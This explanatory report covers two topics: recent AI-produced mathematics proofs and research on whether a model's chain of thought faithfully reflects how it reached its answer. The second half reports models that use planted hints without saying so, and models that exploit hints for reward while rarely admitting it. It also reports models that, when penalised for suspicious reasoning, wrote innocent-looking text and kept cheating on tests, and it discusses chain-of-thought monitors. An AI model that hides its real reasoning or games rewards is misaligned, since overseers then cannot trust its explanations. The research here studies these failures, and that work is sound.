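The blogger vzocca notes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the proof already existed, and that the model's one original contribution was to combine them. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The new arrangements come from more complicated number systems, whose points don't form a regular grid in the plane. The model used a weak version of one of the theorems, and the mathematicians who wrote up the result added the stronger version.

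### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Viscosity smooths the motion out, while the term (u · ∇)u can concentrate it. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether this concentration could make the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that this can happen, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

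About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, as TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports. If they all ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about a century.

Who supplied the method is disputed. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of using leaked details of their research. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Choosing an approach is a large part of solving a problem like this, so if a hint from Buckmaster's work did reach OpenAI, people had already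 done some of the search for the agents.

### Four thousand problems

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, which it had given about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot setting.

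Most reports count 372 results in OpenAI's collection. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes these as "families of related results", so one family can include several manuscripts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377. It is unclear why the counts differ, but the number of families depends on how one groups the manuscripts, and OpenAI has revised the collection since publishing it.

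According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found that 42 per cent of the results came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

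Mathematicians had left these problems unsolved, so a 6 per cent success rate is more impressive than it would be on an examination. The number of attempts is also useful to know, because companies often announce only their successes. When OpenAI published ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the team had also tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

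One proof in the October release concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had hoped to settle the same question for fractions by finding a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release.

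### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs that make ζ(s) zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the zeros that matter here all have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that the real part is always exactly ½.

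The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that no zero has a real part above some fixed number θ, where θ is less than 1. Until 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved the hypothesis with θ = ⅞. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so the proof also rules out real parts below ⅛, which brings the excluded region to a quarter of the strip.

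Ignoring constants and logarithms, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x could be off by about x^θ, so a smaller θ gives a better guarantee. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The error in the estimate could be about 10²¹ with θ = ⅞, but only about 10¹² with θ = ½.

One way to prove such a statement starts by giving every whole number a score. The score is 0 if the square of a prime divides the number. Otherwise it is +1 if the number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. The scores for 1 to 10 are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. These scores are also the coefficients of 1/ζ(s), which becomes infinite wherever ζ(s) is zero. If the total of the scores up to X never grows faster than roughly X^θ, then 1/ζ(s) stays finite to the right of θ, and ζ has no zeros there. So proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis amounts to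 showing that the +1s and −1s cancel well enough.

Quanta Magazine reports that the model found hidden connections between old concepts and didn't need a new one, although mathematicians had long expected that it would take one. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had developed some of the tools while working on a different problem. That problem concerned cubic Gauss sums, which had puzzled mathematicians since the 19th century. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page manuscript proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular factors, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

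The result is still significant. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that an October proof would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human.

People and models quickly built on the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) enlarges the region known to have no zeros. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a mathematician had the idea of working in a different number system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the mathematician improved it. Its result, θ = 599/600, is much weaker than ⅞, but any θ below 1 is enough to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full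 Riemann hypothesis, according to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Is a new connection a new idea?

Henry Yuen is well placed to judge one of the August results, because the model solved a problem he had left open. In 2016 he proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls at least at a modest rate as the number of copies grows, but he couldn't prove that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's proof starts where his paper stopped, then uses tricks that specialists in other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". He had tried the problem on GPT-5.5 a month earlier without much progress.

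In August, Anthropic's Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros of the zeta function have a real part of ½, up from the 41.6 per cent mathematicians had already proved. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

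But this idea also connected things people already knew. Mathematicians had a formula about pairs of zeros, but they had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to get a bound like Claude's from it. Claude replaced that assumption with standard facts about matrices. In a suitable matrix, each pair of zeros off the centre line adds one positive and one negative direction, which limits how many such pairs there can be.

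So Maynard's "new real idea" and Dunn's "synthesis of well-known ideas" may describe much the same kind of achievement. Swanson also combined known facts when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, but that took only a few steps, and these proofs need hundreds of pages. Finding the right combination is also hard. If a field has 1,000 standard techniques, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, and someone must still work out how to fit the chosen five together.

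### Which ingredients produced the results

All of these systems are language models, so their training began with mostly human writing. The table shows what else is known about how each result was produced.

| Result | Corpus training | Reinforcement learning | Search | Verifier | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Data not disclosed | Not disclosed | Long chains of thought, amount not disclosed | Mathematicians checked the proof | People wrote it up and strengthened one part |
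| Share of zeta zeros (August) | Data not disclosed | Not disclosed | 650 failed ideas, 60 agents checking | Lean proof | A request to try the Riemann hypothesis, then encouragement |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Data not disclosed | Not disclosed | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Lean proof | Source of the method disputed |
| Typical October result | Data not disclosed | Not disclosed | One agent, three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | Lean proof for a third to 42 per cent | Usually one prompt |
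| Quasi-Riemann (October) | Data not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not the standard procedure, amount not disclosed | Lean proof | Not disclosed |

The two columns on training are the least informative. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of training for the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof to August 28, only 11 days before the company published the proof. The same model had resolved more than 100 open problems by September 21. OpenAI's October announcement of further results from that model doesn't mention training data or reinforcement learning.

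In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who describes the system behind the May result as a new, then unreleased reasoning model tuned to think at length in words. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, so it probably contributed to the result, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

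A published Lean proof confirms a result, but it doesn't show whether a verifier also guided the search or supplied rewards during training. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for the ten August results, the model wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments and people had prepared the manuscripts with its help. Those Lean proofs therefore didn't produce the results, although a verifier may still have helped to train the model.

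Claude's run shows the importance of search most clearly. According to Anthropic's log, the core ideas came from two of the attempts. One raised the share of zeros to a half, and the other raised it to two-thirds. The log lists 30 attempts at the Riemann hypothesis itself as refuted, closed or unused.

Human data was clearly essential, because the models would have had nothing to combine without it. The quasi-Riemann proof uses tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł had recently developed. Terence Tao makes the broader point in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians spent centuries building and rebuilding the theories in these models' training data.

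These results therefore show that a system built on human data can solve problems that people could not. They leave open whether human data alone was enough, because none of them came from a base model with nothing added. Finding out would require giving the base model the same problems and the same amount of search as the finished system, then comparing the two. That experiment could also help with the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds, but only the companies have the models needed to run it.

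### Problems with known answers

The companies choose which open problems to attempt and which results to announce, so their successes don't show how reliable a system is. The First Proof project, run by mathematicians, offers a fairer test. Each batch has ten research problems that their contributors have solved without posting the solutions online. At least a couple of the problems in the first batch had been open for years before the contributors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

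According to Tao, four AI systems attempted the second batch of ten problems, using models that were public on May 28, 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and writing quality. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

A problem counted as solved if at least one of the four systems passed, so any single system may solve fewer than seven in ten. Each problem also had a human solution, so the test can't show that AI exceeds people. But it is good evidence that models can produce research-level proofs they have never seen. The systems tested were also older than those that produced the autumn results.

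Models do worse on less clearly defined research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

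A model can solve famous problems by reusing existing ideas, as the quasi-Riemann proof shows. Relying on first attempts may be a more serious weakness, though people can partly make up for it. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of its own finding about the zeros. Its human supervisors told it to "believe in itself" and "keep going", and it went through 650 failed ideas before reaching the full result. In mathematics, a proof checker can also show which attempt is right, but there is no such check to correct a model that prefers its own weak report to a better one by a person.

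### Posing problems and forming concepts

People chose nearly all the problems these systems solved. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, points out that research also involves choosing questions and developing definitions and conjectures. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Tao also treats theory building as at least as important as solving problems, and as needing its own analysis.

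Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, divides mathematical creativity into four kinds:

- **Formalizing a practice.** Alan Turing turned the work of a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, the Turing machine.
- **Borrowing from science.** Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to tell apart abstract systems that change over time.
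- **Solving a problem.** This can mean finding an example with some property, or inventing a theory. Évariste Galois, for instance, explained which polynomial equations have solutions in terms of roots by associating a group of permutations with each equation.
- **Connecting distant fields.** The value comes from a link that nobody had expected.

Gangloff argues that being good at one kind of discovery doesn't make a system good at the others. In his view, current models mostly search through and recombine existing ideas, which suits them to finding examples and to straightforward transfers between fields. If that is all they do, they cannot invent a new kind of object, however long they search. A program that looks for better examples of a known kind of object never has to decide what kind to look for, whereas Turing had to see that a clerk's routine could be a mathematical object. Gangloff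 accepts that it is an open question whether models are limited to recombination.

In August, he could still describe the best-known results of AI search systems as almost entirely examples and constructions. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, and most of the rest prove or disprove general statements. This is evidence against the view that AI can only find examples. It is much weaker evidence that AI can invent theories, because a proof of a general statement about zeta zeros need not change how anyone thinks about them.

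People usually choose the problems, but Claude partly chose its own in its August run. The researchers asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it gave up and turned to the question of what share of zeros lie on the centre line. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that this was evidence of AI doing interesting research, not "just solving specific problems that are fed into it". However, Claude picked a good existing question, since mathematicians had been improving the bound on that share for years.

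Mathematicians haven't yet adopted a concept from any of these proofs as they adopted Galois's groups, but it is too soon to expect that. Tao explains that mathematicians take a long time to find a result's proper form and put it in textbooks. The new sieve in the quasi-Riemann proof might be useful far beyond that problem, or mathematicians might never need it again.

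## Are the steps a model writes the steps it took?

People often read a model's reasoning to learn why it gave an answer. A doctor may want to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis, and a developer may want to know whether a model solved a programming task or cheated the tests. They can learn this from the text only if it is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

### Before the answer or after it

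A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. A model that has written "24 × 20 = 480" and "24 × 5 = 120" can use both products when it adds them, so a chain of thought can be part of the calculation. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected that answer. It may still be accurate, but only if the model can describe how it got the answer rather than how people usually solve such problems.

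Text can also come before the answer without affecting it. The network does a lot of calculation for every token, and it may have already computed 600 by the time it reaches the end of the question. The long multiplication it then writes would play no part in producing the answer, like the one Ana wrote for her teacher. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

Earlier systems usually explained their answers after producing them. In 2022 Iddo Drori and colleagues described a neural network that "solves, explains, and generates" university mathematics problems. It wrote a short program to calculate each answer, then an explanation of the program. The program was an accurate record of the calculation, because running it produced the answer. But neither the program nor the explanation showed how the network had chosen that program.

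### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply look up a network's real reasons, so most tests of faithfulness change something and see what happens to the answer. One common test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Here is how it would work for a question about which planet has the shortest day:

1. The model answers without a hint and chooses B, Jupiter, which is right.
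2. The researcher picks a wrong option at random, say C, Saturn. The new prompt adds that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is C.
3. The model now chooses C, so the researcher counts it as influenced. If it had stayed with B or switched to D, the case would not count.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought. If it discusses how fast the planets spin, misstates the length of Saturn's day and never mentions the professor, the case scores 0. If it says that the professor is probably right, the case scores 1.

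If 30 of 100 questions produce a switch to the hinted answer, and the model acknowledges the hint in 12 of those, its score is 40 per cent. (A few switches may happen by chance, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. Those cases count against the model even though the hint had no effect.)

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the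 hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Young used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. Two different judging methods scored them. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. Here are the scores for seven of the 12 models:

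| Model | Hints acknowledged, by phrases and panel | By Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Size made little difference. QwQ and OLMo both have 32 billion parameters, but Claude judged their scores to be 25 points apart. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79 per cent of the time, but they acknowledged being told that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36 per cent of the time.

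The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. The professor hint scores 54 per cent overall by Claude's judgement, the second lowest of the five written hints, but 97 per cent by phrases and panel, the highest. A model might write "The professor says C, but let me check" and then give an astronomical argument for C. The phrase search would accept this, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint might not. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgements, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

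DeepSeek-R1's score of 75 per cent is also nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A hint score therefore means little without the exact hint and judging rule. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers treated such cases as faithful, but many models failed to mention the cue there too, so the score also depends on whether these cases are counted.

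In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the chains of thought with the answers users read. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55 per cent of cases, in both in 32 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hint-influenced answers contained such a word. Part of this gap comes from length, because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and so is more likely to include common words on the list, such as "source" and "evaluation". Still, someone who reads only the answer will miss many of the influences that the chain of thought mentions.

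### Interfering with the reasoning

Hint tests look for something missing from the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead tested whether the text affects the answer. They changed the reasoning of a model with 175 billion parameters in four ways:

| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Whether the model has already settled on an answer | Removing all of it changed under 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions, but over 60% on algebra problems |
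| Add a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model uses what it has written | Similar differences between subjects |
| Replace it with dots | Whether extra tokens help regardless of content | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword it | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary population owned a television, and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 per cent of the population. The researchers then replaced the 24 in its reasoning with 20. The model went on to calculate 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead. The 24 in the question hadn't changed, so the model was relying on its own text rather than working from the question again.

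Models seem to rely on written reasoning most when they can't answer correctly without it. On the easiest science questions, this model scored 96 per cent with or without a chain of thought, but on the algebra problems, the chain of thought raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could solve more of the problems without writing out steps. Written reasoning can also affect answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, removing it changed many answers but barely changed accuracy.

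These tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness, but they can't prove that a text is faithful. A model may rely on every line it writes and still not mention the professor. Barez and colleagues add that edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write itself, so if the answer changes, the cause could be the unfamiliar text rather than the missing step.

### One sentence at a time

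Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer version of the cutting test to 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model one sentence alone and recorded how often it reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. If a conclusion really depends on a chain of steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. Here are some results for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and for school mathematics problems:

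| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

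Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative if the individual steps don't matter and the model does about as well without any. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review containing "very, very slow", and any one step was enough to produce the answer "negative". They call reasoning scaffolding if it greatly improves accuracy but no single step matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 per cent of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2 per cent when told to answer directly, but removing a sentence almost never changed its answer.

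But low necessity doesn't mean the model could have skipped the step. Suppose a model writes Ana's three lines, 24 × 20 = 480, 24 × 5 = 120 and 480 + 120 = 600. If a researcher deletes the first line, the answer stays the same, because the third line repeats the 480. The model may still have needed to write the first line to get the 480. Kimi's sufficiency score is also hard to explain. One sentence of working rarely contains a whole solution, so a model that can't answer directly shouldn't recover the answer from one sentence 91 per cent of the time. Perhaps Kimi solved the problem again during the test.

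The most faithful result in the table, o4-mini's, has a worse problem. With a single sentence of reasoning, the model recovered its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time, although a review has only two possible labels and a coin flip would recover the answer half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini usually gave no usable answer in these tests and the scoring counted this as a change. If so, its necessity score is inflated too. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models rely on their steps because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but o4-mini is one of their main examples, so this conclusion is much weaker than it appears from the table.

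### Answers that come early

Boppana and colleagues found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning. They detected this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Their study, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), calls the text written after that point "performative".

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to find this point. Basu and Chakraborty corrupted steps at different positions, cut off everything after them and measured the effect on the model's answer. They report that steps stopped having an effect about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text. The last part of a long chain of thought may therefore read like careful checking even though it can no longer change the answer.

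Du and colleagues asked whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They stopped a model after each step and had it finish the solution 50 times from there. If V(s) is the share of these attempts that reach the model's original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the share after it adds step a, then the step's importance is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that look almost equally important but differed in their effect on where its attempts ended. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, had no effect. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, led it to a wrong sign, and the number of attempts that reached its final answer rose from 26 to 47 out of 50.

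Language models used as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allows. A model trained for this task came close to that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but remained far from it on solutions with correct ones. These shortfalls matter because developers increasingly use such judges to diagnose errors and to reward individual steps in training.

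Du and colleagues also found that a small Qwen model was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61 per cent of its solutions with thinking mode on, compared with 24 per cent with it off. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But their test cuts a solution short at each step and lets the model go on reasoning from there. A pupil who is good at long multiplication is almost certain to get 24 × 25 right, but may still need to write out every line of working. A high score from the start can therefore mean either that the model already knows the answer or that it reliably finds it by reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut the text short and demanded an immediate answer, which is a better test of whether the model needs the rest.

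### What rewards for answers do to the reasoning

Since RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, a chain of thought that the model ignores can earn as much as one that it uses. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this does to the text. They define the causal importance of reasoning as

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

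Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, and p_k is the probability the model gives its eventual answer when the researchers cut the text after token k. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent throughout, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 10 per cent until the last few tokens and then jumps to 99 per cent, CIR is about 0.72 with base-2 logarithms.

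The researchers also measured sufficiency, which they defined differently from Basu and Chakraborty. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass with several steps missing.

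Training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from a collection of puzzles and exercises improved its accuracy, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. In geometry, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections that it used and that another model could check. In a task about rearranging matrices, it got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

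To test whether the weak reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On the tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended low, the model improved about as much or more without any reasoning. The two scores rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. So a model trained on outcome rewards can still come to depend on its written reasoning, but the rewards don't encourage this when a shortcut works just as well.

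Training on a small set of good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy. However, a model can earn a high CIR by staying uncertain until late in the text, so a high CIR doesn't show that the model is reporting its reasons.

Basu and Chakraborty also cite a finding by Han and colleagues that RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. More worryingly, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Training on the reasoning text itself can also backfire. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI in which training penalised models for suspicious reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

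### Incomplete but still informative

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring, even though nobody should take it at face value. METR compares the text to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" immediately, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. If using a hint takes several steps, the model has to write some of them down.

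To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B hard mathematics problems that they had failed all ten times they tried. The answers were whole numbers, so the models had little chance of guessing them. Each problem came with a clue that revealed the answer, and some of the 131 clues took work to decipher. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. A model that solved a problem had almost certainly used the clue.

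METR used a relaxed test of faithfulness, which a chain of thought passed if it either mentioned using a clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. This passes because the calculation is there, even though the dream is made up. Among 21,272 solutions that used clues too complex to decipher without writing out the steps, METR found only three that plausibly failed the test.

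Another model, OpenAI's o3, read each solution without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the solutions that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even when the clue was trivial, it caught about 99 per cent. This is strong evidence that incomplete reasoning can still reveal what a model is doing. But false alarms would be a problem if cheating were rare. If 100 of 10,000 solutions used a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of those and 376 honest ones.

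METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models follow clues they usually ignored, and this may have made them more open about using the clues. Its results held up when other prompts put modest pressure on the models to hide their reasoning. In any case, the argument applies only when a model needs to write out its steps to succeed.

### The dispute over explanation

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard than METR because they are asking about explanation. They require that changing a step can change the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, that the text includes every critical cause, and that the steps are sound. The last condition is odd because unsound reasoning can be reported faithfully, as when Ben accurately reports his two wrong products in his homework. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do the same, but they still list soundness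 as a necessary condition.

In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next line without mentioning the change. Something outside the written steps corrected the error. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by carrying digits, although its internal calculation worked differently. They suggest that this is a general problem for transformers, because a network can follow several routes to an answer at once, while text can describe only one at a time.

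They also criticize other researchers. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and they estimate that 217 of the papers base a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, it was 14 of 35. The first version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the total at 244.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, responded to this growing distrust by arguing that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 per cent of hint-influenced answers counted as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had failed. For one model, replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in up to 60 per cent of cases, so the text had affected those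 answers.

They also generated 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the probability that at least one in a sample of k mentions the hint, by analogy with pass@k. For the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90 per cent at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B, the highest of the three models, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting, it hardly rose with k. Even the highest figure is only weakly reassuring, because a user normally sees one chain of thought, and a model that mentioned the professor in only 13 per cent of its attempts at every question would have an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16.

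Their most interesting result is that a hint can influence the answer through the text without appearing in it. In the question about the planets, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write the wrong length for Saturn's day, and that false statement might then produce the answer C. The text does contribute to the answer, but a reader who wants to know why the model went wrong will blame its knowledge of astronomy instead of the professor's opinion.

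The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a related criticism of how people read the work of Turpin and colleagues. Their test shows that a question can affect the answer by routes other than the written reasoning, but the reasoning may also have a large effect.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. They also say that a chain of thought need not include every internal computation, and they support using the text for monitoring. The two sides still disagree about how much an omission matters. For someone using the text as an explanation, leaving out the decisive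 cause is a serious failure, even if every written step contributed to the answer.

Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that people rationalise too. They point out that a court can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, and that training can teach a model to hide its aims. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. A false reason can lead a clinician to the wrong decision whether it came from a person or a model, so the practical problem doesn't depend on holding machines to a special standard.

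### Frontier models that need to write less

Hint tests have become harder to run on newer models. METR notes that Anthropic had trouble with them when it evaluated Claude Opus 4, because the model often ignored the hints. Ignoring a planted answer is good behaviour, but it leaves researchers with few cases to score.

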